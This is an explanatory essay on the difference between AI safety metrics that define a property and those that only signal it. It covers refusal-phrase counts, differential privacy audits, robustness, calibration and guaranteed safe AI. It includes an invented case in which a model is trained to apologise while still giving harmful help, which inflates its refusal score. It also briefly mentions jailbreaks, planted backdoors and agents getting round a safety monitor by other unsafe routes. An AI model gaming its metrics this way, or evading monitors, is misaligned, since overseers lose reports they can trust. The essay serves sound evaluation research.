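# AI safety metrics that define a property and metrics that only signal it

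## What it means for a metric to define a property or to signal it

A metric is a number that researchers compute to find out whether an AI system has a safety property, such as giving accurate answers, withholding help from someone planning an attack, or not leaking private data. For example, they might ask a language model a thousand questions and count the correct answers, or send it a thousand harmful requests and count the replies that contain an apology. Tables of results usually label a metric with the name of a property, so a count of apologies may appear in a column headed "refusal" or "harmlessness".

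A constitutive metric defines a property, while an indicator metric only signals it. For example, a model's accuracy on a stated population of questions is the share of them that it answers correctly, so anyone who sees a high share and trusts the estimate knows that the model is accurate on those questions. The share of replies that contain an apology is an indicator metric for withholding harmful help. Models that decline usually apologise, but a model can also apologise and then help, or decline without apologising. A high share of apologies is therefore evidence that a model withholds harmful help, and someone relying on it needs a further reason to think that the evidence holds for that model.

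Philosophers and psychologists each developed a version of this distinction long before language models existed. Neither version fits AI metrics exactly, but the mismatches are informative.

### Criterion and symptom

Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a philosophical version of this distinction in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. He observed that when people are asked "How do you know that so-and-so is the case?", they sometimes answer with a criterion and sometimes with a symptom. His example is angina, in the old sense of a severe sore throat. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says she found the bacillus in the patient's blood has given the defining criterion, while one who says the patient's throat is inflamed has given a symptom, something experience has taught us to expect alongside the criterion.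 Saying that a man with the bacillus has angina is a tautology, or a loose way of stating the definition, but saying that a man has angina whenever his throat is inflamed is a hypothesis that could be false.

Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* gives a plainer example. The criterion of a goal in football is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play. Someone outside the stadium can tell from a sudden roar that the home side has scored, but "goal" doesn't mean a roar, and a crowd can roar at other things. Hertzberg describes criteria as the grounds that are constitutive of a word's role in a practice, and contrasts them with grounds that depend on empirical connections. "Constitutive" has much the same sense when it describes a metric.

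Wittgenstein himself pointed out the main limit of this parallel. He thought that in most cases, a person asked which phenomenon was the criterion and which was the symptom could only decide arbitrarily on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding, and he did not regard this as a deplorable lack of clarity. Ordinary words such as "honest" and "safe" also lack a settled criterion, so until somebody defines honesty, there is no answer to whether a metric is constitutive of it. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Blue Book* (2014) picks out a remark about the word "wishing" that applies to such definitions: anyone who wants a sharp boundary is free to draw it where he likes, but it will never entirely coincide with the way people use the word.

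Criteria also change. In Hertzberg's example, the legal criterion for death in some countries has moved from the heart to the brain. Wittgenstein noted that people are easily persuaded to define a word by what used to be a symptom. An AI developer could do this deliberately, by announcing that "refusal" shall mean a reply that contains a refusal phrase. Counting those phrases would then measure refusal by definition, but it would be no better at measuring withheld help, which is what the people who cared about refusal cared about.

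Wittgenstein's "criterion" is also less strict than "constitutive metric". A little before the angina passage, he treats behaviour such as holding one's cheek as the criterion of another person's toothache. He then imagines that observers have found a red patch on the cheek to accompany this behaviour, and he treats the patch as a mere symptom. But people can hold their cheeks while pretending to have toothache, so his word covers both things that settle the matter and things that only normally settle it. Hertzberg thinks the *Blue Book* passage shaped the later debate about criteria in ways that Wittgenstein's own use of the word does not really warrant. A constitutive metric has to settle the matter every time, as the ball crossing the line does. A metric that resembles the held cheek is an indicator, even if pointing at it is a natural way to teach the word.

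### Reflective and formative measurement

Psychologists and sociologists who design questionnaires often work with constructs, which are properties such as anxiety or social standing that people can't observe directly and infer from what they can observe. Measurement theory for questionnaires describes two ways a construct can relate to the scores on individual questions. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct or bring it about.

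Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write these pictures as equations and show that the formative one is really two. Their example is how healthy people perceive themselves to be, with data on 483 respondents from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. For a reflective model the equation is

*y* = *α* + *λη* + *ε*

where *η* is the hidden trait (perceived health), *y* is the answer to one question, *λ* is the change in the answer that a one-unit change in the trait produces, *α* is a constant and *ε* is error. Two questions fit this picture: how respondents rate their health, and how satisfied they are with it. If perceived health goes up, both answers should go up.

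Other questions in the survey do not fit it. Respondents also reported whether they had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year and whether they had been in hospital or disabled. A spell in hospital plausibly changes how healthy a person feels, while a change in how healthy a person feels need not put anyone in hospital. Bollen and Bauldry treat these answers as causal indicators, with the arrow reversed:

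*η* = *α* + *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ζ*

Each *x* is now an answer that influences the trait, each *γ* is the size of its influence, and *ζ* stands for every other influence, which the questionnaire left out. The remaining possibility is a composite:

*C* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

A composite has no error term because *C* is defined as the weighted sum. The researcher applies the weights *w*, which have no causal meaning.

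In the terms used for AI metrics, a causal indicator is an indicator metric that influences the property it signals. Formative models can use causal indicators, so a metric in a formative model is not necessarily constitutive. A medical record, for example, influences perceived health but is not part of what "perceived health" means. Two people with identical records can feel quite differently about their health, and the term *ζ* allows for this. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) argues that a causal-indicator equation is a hypothesis about what produces variation in a construct, and that it does not show that the chosen indicators exhaust the construct.

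The literature on questionnaires often fails to separate indicators that define a construct from indicators that cause it. In *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, Muñoz (2025) first writes the construct as identical (≡) to a weighted sum of its indicators, then describes the indicators as causing the construct and coming before it. The comparison table in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, an article on health questionnaires, likewise describes the indicators as both forming and causing the construct. These descriptions can't both be true, because nothing can cause itself. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) reviewed the published criticisms of formative measurement and listed the failure to separate causal from composite indicators among the most common faults in the critics' arguments.

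Composites are the better match. Accuracy on 1,000 questions is a composite because it is the sum of 1,000 marks, each 1 or 0 and each weighted by one thousandth. But Kruasom points out that a weighting rule can define a score algebraically while any claim about what the construct means still needs justification. Bollen and Bauldry, for example, allow a researcher to combine age, sex and race into a single "demographic" composite for convenience, though hardly any concept unites them. Similarly, a researcher can average a person's income, schooling and job prestige, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that the average is social standing. So a composite yields a constitutive metric only when the property itself is defined as that weighted sum.

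Reflective models and indicator metrics also match only loosely. In a reflective model, a hidden trait causes the score. The property that an indicator metric signals need not be hidden or cause the score. Refusal phrases probably accompany withheld help because the same training produced both, not because one causes the other. A model's score on a quick arithmetic quiz may signal its accuracy on tax returns, which isn't hidden, since anyone with enough tax returns and time could measure it directly.

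The advice on how to tell the two cases apart carries over best from this literature. Bollen and Bauldry report that no definitive statistical test separates causal from reflective indicators. They recommend a thought experiment, which is to imagine the trait changing and ask whether all the scores would change, then imagine one score changing and ask whether the trait would change. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* audits a business index that counts words in six categories, and concedes that its data cannot settle whether the six counts are manifestations of one underlying attribute or ingredients of an index.

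### The definitions and the test

A constitutive metric is one whose value is, by the property's definition, all or part of that property. An indicator metric tends to vary with a property but is not part of its definition, so either can change without the other. One can tell them apart by supposing that the evaluator could run every item in the population instead of a sample, which would remove sampling error. If the score could still change while the property, as defined, stayed the same, the metric is an indicator; otherwise it is constitutive.

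The "could" in that question concerns only the definition. Even if every model examined had used refusal phrases exactly when it withheld help, the answer would still be yes, because the definition of withholding help doesn't mention phrases. This test differs from Bollen and Bauldry's thought experiment, which is about what would cause what. To apply it, an evaluator needs a definition of the property but no theory of how the model works.

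Many definitions have several components, and a metric that supplies only one of them is partly constitutive. Suppose a developer defines "appropriate refusal" as a pair of rates, the share of harmful requests on which the model withholds help and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The withholding rate cannot change without changing the pair, but the pair can change while the withholding rate stays the same, for instance if the model begins to refuse requests for recipes. To find out whether a constitutive metric is the whole of a property or only a part, the evaluator therefore also asks whether the property could change while the score stays the same. Wittgenstein's angina is a case of this kind, if his wording is taken literally. An inflammation caused by a bacillus has two components, and a healthy carrier has the bacillus without the inflammation.

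The test can give a wrong answer in two cases. The first is when the developer averages the two rates into one number. If one rate rises three points and the other falls three points, the average stays the same, so the withholding rate seems to have moved without the property. Holding the other components fixed during the test avoids this. The second is when the property depends on a threshold. If "safe enough" means withholding help on at least 95% of harmful requests, a move from 96% to 97% doesn't change the verdict, even though the verdict depends only on the withholding rate. In that case, the test should be run on the rate instead of the verdict.

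Whether a metric defines a property or only signals it depends on how the property is defined, so the same score can define a narrow property and only signal a broad one. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main contest in computer vision. A program gets five guesses per picture, and the picture counts as correct if the official label is among them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes two sets of guesses for a photograph of a dog in the street. One program offers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", and scores a point because the official label is "miniature schnauzer". Another offers two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all of them plausible, and scores nothing. The metric defines top-five accuracy against ImageNet's labels, but it only signals how well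 a program recognises what is in pictures, and on that photograph the signal is misleading.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the move from narrow to broad claims into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Generalization goes from a sample to the population behind it, extrapolation from one benchmark to others like it, and conceptualization from benchmarks to a task in general, such as "image classification". Conceptualization rests mostly on argument about whether the benchmark captures the task. They cite an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores were therefore a much better signal of how programs would rank on new photographs than of how well each would do.

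The table gives the result of the test for some of the cases so far, and for one that comes next.

| Score | Property, as defined | Could the score move while the property stays put? | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of right answers over a population of medical exam questions | Accuracy on that population | No | Constitutive |
| Share of right answers over a population of medical exam questions | Being a competent doctor | Yes, by better exam technique | Indicator |
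| Share of harmful requests on which the model withholds help | "Appropriate refusal", as a pair of rates | No, with the other rate held still | Partly constitutive |
| Share of replies containing a refusal phrase | Withholding harmful help | Yes, by a change of wording | Indicator |
| Share of replies containing a refusal phrase | Using refusal phrases | No | Constitutive |

### An invented example: accuracy

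The numbers in this example and the next are invented. An evaluator defines a property as the share of a very large population of medical exam questions, each equally likely to come up, that a model answers correctly. A stated population with stated frequencies is a fixed task distribution. She cannot test the model on all of the questions, so she draws 1,000 at random, and the model gets 870 right.

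Her estimate of 87% has sampling error. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent draws, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000), or about 1.06 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.1 points either way, from 84.9% to 89.1%. Four times as many questions would halve the width. Another draw of 1,000 might have given 861 or 883 instead of 870 for the same model. The sample score still estimates the property itself, but it can change while the property stays the same, which is why the test begins by imagining there is no sampling error.

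Leaked questions are a different fault, but they too do not change the relation between metric and property. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions were in the model's training data and that the model had memorised the answers. It gets all 500 of those right, and 370 of the 500 it has never seen, so the total is again 870. Its accuracy over the population, however, is about 74%. The interval of 2.1 points does not reflect this error, because the formula assumes that the model and the questions are independent. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient, though not strictly necessary, to justify reading a test score as an estimate of expected performance: the model and the items are independent, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Developers who adapt their models to earlier results on the same test weaken the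 independence between model and items. This does not always invalidate the inference, but it can widen the error bounds considerably and so require a larger sample.

The evaluator in the leaked case has a bad estimate of a metric that defines the property she is measuring, and she can fix the estimate by using new questions. If she had wanted to know whether the model would make a competent doctor, new questions would have given her a more accurate exam score, but they would not have shown whether exam scores predict competence as a doctor.

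### An invented example: refusal phrases

The evaluator now turns to withholding harmful help, which she defines as the share of harmful requests, over a fixed population of them, to which the model gives no harmful help. She draws 1,000 requests. Reading 1,000 replies is slow work, so she has a program search them for a standard refusal phrase. It finds the phrase in 900, and she records a score of 90%. Later a colleague reads every reply and sorts them by whether they contain harmful help:

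| | No harmful help | Harmful help | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the phrase | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Lacks the phrase | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The model withheld help on 91% of the requests, so the phrase score is off by one point. It is that close partly by luck, because the phrase misclassifies 130 replies but the two kinds of error nearly cancel: 60 replies apologise and then help, and 70 decline in other words. The phrase is still informative. Harmful help appears in under 7% of the replies that contain the phrase and in 30% of those that don't. This makes the phrase adequate for a quick check of this model in its current form.

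Then the developer trains the model to open every reply with the phrase, and changes nothing else. The phrase score rises ten points to 100%. Withholding, the property as defined, stays at 91%, because the 90 replies that gave harmful help still give it, now after an apology. Since the phrase now appears in every reply, finding it no longer gives the evaluator any evidence about whether a reply withholds harmful help.

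The phrase score can also stay the same while withholding changes. If the developer instead left the phrasing alone but trained the model to go on and help after every apology, the phrase score would remain at 90% and withholding would drop to 7%, the 70 replies that decline without the phrase. With a million requests, the evaluator would know the phrase rate to within less than a tenth of a point, but her estimate of withholding would be as wrong as before. Experiments are needed to find out how much phrase counts and withheld help differ in real systems, but it follows from the definitions alone that they can differ.

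The developer's training run is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. This law is the main reason the distinction matters in practice. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever noise separates the score from the goal; an extreme score may lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds; an intervention may break the causal link between score and goal; and another agent with its own aims may exploit the score. The refusal-phrase case is a causal break of the kind they call metric manipulation, where somebody sets the metric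 directly and leaves the goal unchanged. All four mechanisms need a gap between score and goal. An indicator metric has one by definition, and Manheim and Garrabrant argue that some divergence under selection is unavoidable for any inexact metric. A constitutive metric has no gap between its true value and the property it defines. Optimisation can still make the estimate inaccurate when a developer tunes a model to the sampled questions, and the usual defence is a held-out test, which the evaluator keeps from whoever is tuning the model. The definition also doesn't protect any wider property that people mean by the same word, so a developer who trains hard on medical exam questions can make a model truly more accurate on the exam but no better at looking after patients.

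## The view that some safety properties can be defined and measured exactly

If a constitutive metric has no gap between its true value and the property it defines, one way to avoid misleading scores is to start with the definition. Researchers who do this first state the property mathematically, then compute the quantity in that statement or prove a bound on it. The remaining questions are technical, such as how tight the bound is or how many samples an estimate needs.

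The best argument for this approach is that a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet, which a determined attacker will look for. Testing a system against a thousand attacks shows only how it holds up against those thousand.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the most developed example. Census offices, hospitals and technology companies want to publish statistics or train models on records about people without exposing any one person. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trusted server that answers questions about sensitive records it holds. The server works out the true answer, adds random noise and returns the result. Choosing how much noise to add requires a definition of privacy. The idea behind the definition is that the output should be almost equally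 likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data.

An algorithm *A* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set of outputs *E*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

*A* is an algorithm that uses random numbers to turn a dataset into an output, such as a survey total or a trained model. The datasets *D* and *D*′ are neighbouring if they differ in one record. In the version most common in machine learning, one dataset has an extra record; in others, one record has a different value. *E* is any set of outputs an attacker might look for, such as "the published average is above 40". The probabilities come from the algorithm's random numbers, so the inequality requires no assumptions about how people behave or which records are typical.

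The parameter *ε* (epsilon) limits how much changing one record can change the probability of any outcome. At *ε* = 0 the probability can't change, and at *ε* = 1 it can increase or decrease by a factor of at most about 2.7. The parameter *δ* (delta) is a small allowance, often one in a million or less, for rare outcomes that exceed this limit. If both are zero, privacy is perfect but the output is useless. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the output must have the same distribution for every dataset.

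*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest *ε* that satisfies the differential privacy inequality for a given *δ* as the algorithm's "true privacy" parameter. This number is the algorithm's level of differential privacy at that *δ*, so it can't change while the level stays the same.

### A worked case: randomised response

Randomised response is a survey technique with an *ε* simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have taken an illegal drug. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

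Someone who has taken the drug answers "yes" with probability 3/4, of which 1/2 comes from answering truthfully and 1/4 from the second coin. Someone who hasn't taken it can answer "yes" only because of the second coin, which happens with probability 1/4.

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has taken the drug | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Has not taken the drug | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The neighbouring datasets here are two versions of one person's record, "has taken" and "has not taken". In each column the larger probability is three times the smaller. The inequality therefore holds with *δ* = 0 whenever exp(*ε*) is at least 3. We can calculate the smallest such *ε*, which is ln 3 or about 1.10, from these probabilities without running a survey or simulating an attack.

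It also limits what anyone can learn about a person from their answer. Suppose someone who sees the answer had thought there was a 10% chance that this respondent had taken the drug. After a "yes", the chance is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.225), or 25%. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 3:9, and a threefold increase is the most that this answer can justify. The researcher can still learn about the group. If *p* is the share of people who have taken the drug, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 35% answering "yes" implies that *p* is about 20%.

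If the researcher asks the same person again with fresh coins, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from someone who has taken the drug as from someone who hasn't. The *ε* for both answers together is 2 ln 3, or about 2.20. In general, the total *ε* for separate releases is at most the sum of their individual *ε* values.

What counts as a small *ε* is a matter of judgement. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* reports that theorists often advocate a value of about 1. Larger values are common in machine learning. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, where ordinary training reached over 99% accuracy. The best private training reached only 60% with a proved *ε* of about 1, and needed an *ε* of about 8 to pass 80%. At *ε* = 8 the permitted ratio is about 3,000, so the guarantee is weak.

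### Proofs bound the loss from above and attacks bound it from below

Nobody can list the output probabilities of a neural network trained over thousands of steps, so its true *ε* is usually unknown. Researchers instead bound it from above and below.

The first tool is a proof. The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which limits how much any single example can change the model at each step and adds noise. An analyst proves a bound on the privacy loss of one step, then combines the bounds for all the steps to get an upper bound on the true *ε*. This upper bound can be too high because the usual proof assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model, whereas a developer may publish only the final one, or only let people query it. Developers with a proved *ε* of 8 therefore have reason to hope that the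 true value is much lower.

The second tool is an audit, which simulates a privacy attack. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The auditor chooses a dataset and a special record, called a canary. A common canary is a picture with a wrong label, because a model that returns the wrong label has probably memorised it. A coin flip decides whether the canary goes into the training data. The auditor trains the model, scores how likely it seems that the canary was included, and repeats the process many times. The auditor then turns the scores into guesses and counts the errors.

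The error rates give a bound on *ε*, and the derivation takes one step. Let *E* in the definition be the set of outputs that make the auditor guess "present". Its probability is the true-positive rate (TPR) when the canary is in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it isn't. Rearranging the inequality, as in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), gives

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*)/FPR)

and a similar formula applies to guesses of "absent". In the drug survey, an attacker who guesses "has taken the drug" after every "yes" has a TPR of 3/4 and an FPR of 1/4, so the bound is ln 3. This attack is as good as any attack can be, and the lower bound equals the true value.

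Audits also have sampling error, so careful auditors use a low confidence limit for the TPR and a high one for the FPR. If an attack on the survey had 750 hits and 250 false alarms in 1,000 trials of each kind, the limits would be roughly 0.72 and 0.28, and the bound would fall from 1.10 to about 0.94. The number of trials also limits how large an *ε* an audit can establish. With 95% limits, even an attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind could show only that *ε* is at least about 5.8, though the true value might be far higher.

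*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats an audited lower bound above the *ε* that a developer claims as empirical evidence that the claim is false, and such evidence is strong. Audits are needed because a proof is about an algorithm on paper, and the code may not match it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST, describes a set of "privacy hazards", pitfalls that arise when people put the mathematics into practice.

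A low audit result is much weaker evidence, because either a private algorithm or a poor attack can produce it. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines audits that save money by planting many canaries in a single training run, and notes that a bad choice of dataset or guessing method makes the lower bound loose in every kind of audit. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that, with a proved *ε* of 8, audits with random canaries gave average bounds of 0.12 and 0.15 in two experiments, while audits with optimised canaries gave 0.39. Better canaries raise the audit result without making the training algorithm any less private. An audited *ε* is therefore an indicator metric when someone reads it as a measure of how private a model is rather than as a lower bound.

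Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited value of *ε* as well as the proved one. They add a filter to DP-SGD that removes examples that appear to be outliers under the model being trained, and they prove that the filter leaves the proved *ε* unchanged. Earlier audits of ordinary DP-SGD had come within about 30% of the proved bound in several settings. With the filter, a broad set of existing audits gave values near zero, and accuracy barely dropped.

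Modi and colleagues accept two possible explanations: the filtered algorithm may be more private than the theory predicts, or existing audits may fail to detect what it leaks. Canaries tend to be odd examples, so a filter that removes odd examples will defeat many audits whether or not it protects ordinary people's records. The researchers built canaries to get past their own filter, and the filter still helped, which supports the first explanation. But they also warn that the audited value doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, and that it is meaningful only if the audits represent real ones. If the audited value becomes a target, it may stop being a good measure of privacy (Goodhart's law), whereas the proved bound holds however hard anyone optimises.

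### Whether differential privacy is privacy

The main objection to this view is that *ε* may measure the wrong thing. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, writes that loss of privacy usually means failing to control who gets access to information, where it flows or how people use it. Differential privacy addresses a problem that remains even if all of those are solved, which is how to publish statistics about a group without revealing private information about its members. A hospital that sells its patients' records to an advertiser violates their privacy, whatever the value of *ε* for its published statistics.

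The definition also permits some harms that feel like privacy violations. Suppose a differentially private study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises premiums for a smoker who took part. The insurer would have learned the same thing about her if she had stayed out of the study, so the definition doesn't count this as a privacy violation.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. If neighbours differ by one photograph, a guarantee of *ε* = 1 applies to each photograph separately. Someone who contributed eight photographs gets only *ε* = 8 for the whole set, and the permitted ratio rises from 2.7 to about 3,000. Developers who want to protect people have to define neighbours as datasets that differ by everything one person contributed. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in a database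 will be impossible, which is a much broader claim than the inequality supports.

Defenders of the definition can accept all of this and reply that a narrow claim is useful if it is true. Proved bounds can be added, so if one release has a proved *ε* of 1 and another has a proved *ε* of 2, the two together have an *ε* of at most 3, whoever made them. Audited values can't be combined this way because they are lower bounds, and two lower bounds near zero put no limit on the total loss. Nobody can weaken the proved guarantee by processing the output further or comparing it with other databases. Removing names from a dataset doesn't give this kind of protection, because whether somebody can re-identify the people in it depends on what other data they hold.

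The reply seems right within its scope. An organisation can add access controls and rules about purpose to a differentially private release, and the guarantee will still hold. The objection succeeds against anyone who shortens "*ε* = 1 for each person's records" to "private", but it doesn't show that the longer claim is false or useless. Formal definitions of fairness and certified unlearning raise the same issue, and the answer may be less favourable for them if their narrow claims turn out to be less useful.

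### Robust accuracy and calibration

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. The threat model specifies which changes are allowed. A common one lets the attacker alter the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Once someone has stated a threat model and a population of images, robust accuracy defines robustness under those conditions.

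For a simple classifier, evaluators can directly compute whether an image is robustly correct. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the label. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most *r*, the total can shift by at most *r* times the sum of the absolute weights. An image is robustly correct if its total is on the right side of zero by more than that amount.

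For large neural networks this calculation is usually too expensive, so researchers again use attacks and proofs. Suppose an attack finds an error on 450 of 1,000 images, and a verification program proves that 420 others are safe. Robust accuracy on the full set is then between 42% and 55%, with 130 images undecided. The attack gives the upper bound this time, because a high robust accuracy is good while a high *ε* is bad. A researcher who reports only the 55% is assuming that no better attack exists.

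The objection about definitions also applies here, because a score for small changes in brightness doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a road sign that someone has rotated or partly covered with a sticker. For text, even writing the threat model is hard. Researchers can count the characters an attacker changed, but a limit on that count doesn't capture what a person can do by rephrasing a request.

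A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at every level of confidence, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. For a fixed task distribution, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is a definite number. This number is harder to estimate than to define, because a system may give a slightly different confidence for every answer, which leaves only one answer at each level. Evaluators usually sort the answers into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers.

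Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a system gives 62% confidence to 50 answers and gets 39 of them right, which is 78%. It gives 78% confidence to another 50 and gets 31 right, which is 62%. Its confidence is off by 16 points in both groups, but a bin that contains all 100 answers has an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so the measured error is zero. More answers won't fix this unless the evaluator also makes the bins narrower. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because each contains few answers and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated system will usually appear to have some error.

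A calibrated system may know little. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. People can define and estimate calibration, but they need another measure to tell whether forecasts are informative.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Privacy loss, robust accuracy and calibration are each a single quantity. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to define and measure the safety of whole AI systems mathematically too. Their proposal has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it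 fails to.

For a self-driving car, the specification might consist of traffic rules and a ban on collisions. The world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The verifier would have to show that the car meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or violates it with at most some small probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide strong safety guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Developers may also miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that someone has planted in a model, because some are cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Those levels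 require a proof, or at least a known limit on what the verifier has left unchecked.

The claim that a system meets a given specification according to a given world model is as definite as a claim about *ε*, and a valid proof establishes it. But the world model may be wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that if the model is fundamentally mistaken, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that accounts for small errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *q* at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *q*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, that bound is only about 37%, so long plans need very accurate models.

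Proponents of this view have two replies to the worry that the world is too complicated to model. The first, which is convincing, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI system dangerous enough to take control would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system's ability to predict people wouldn't give a human auditor a model she could read and check. Proponents acknowledge that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and interpretable. They propose that the model include a range of things each person might do, and that an action be safe for all of them. However, fewer useful actions will pass as the range gets wider.

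The proposal had made limited progress by 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. The British research funder ARIA has backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for requiring powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

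Both parts of the plan changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the programme's plans to train specialised AI systems because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, revising the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, conceded that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proving properties of software and hardware, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

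ARIA made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of reaching agreement, so they aren't evidence that the approach can't work. But they leave the most ambitious claim, that a verifier could confirm that a powerful general-purpose system is safe, without a demonstration. The best evidence comes from narrower systems. Ammann points to an American military research programme in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carries a crew.

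### Writing the specification

Engineers can write down what a microkernel must never do because its job is clear. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Another option is to measure an easier proxy for harm, but that would be an indicator metric again, subject to Goodhart's law. They also recommend starting with tasks that need only simple specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

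Even simple specifications can be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements to break either condition. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

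An automated check found the mistake by altering the outputs of correct examples and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Such a check needs examples that are known to be correct, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say what is correct. Asking the user helped in a small study of 15 professional developers. They used a tool that showed them example results and asked whether each was what they wanted, and the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

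For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes, so a rule about single actions was a poor substitute for a rule about the whole task. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact figures may change.

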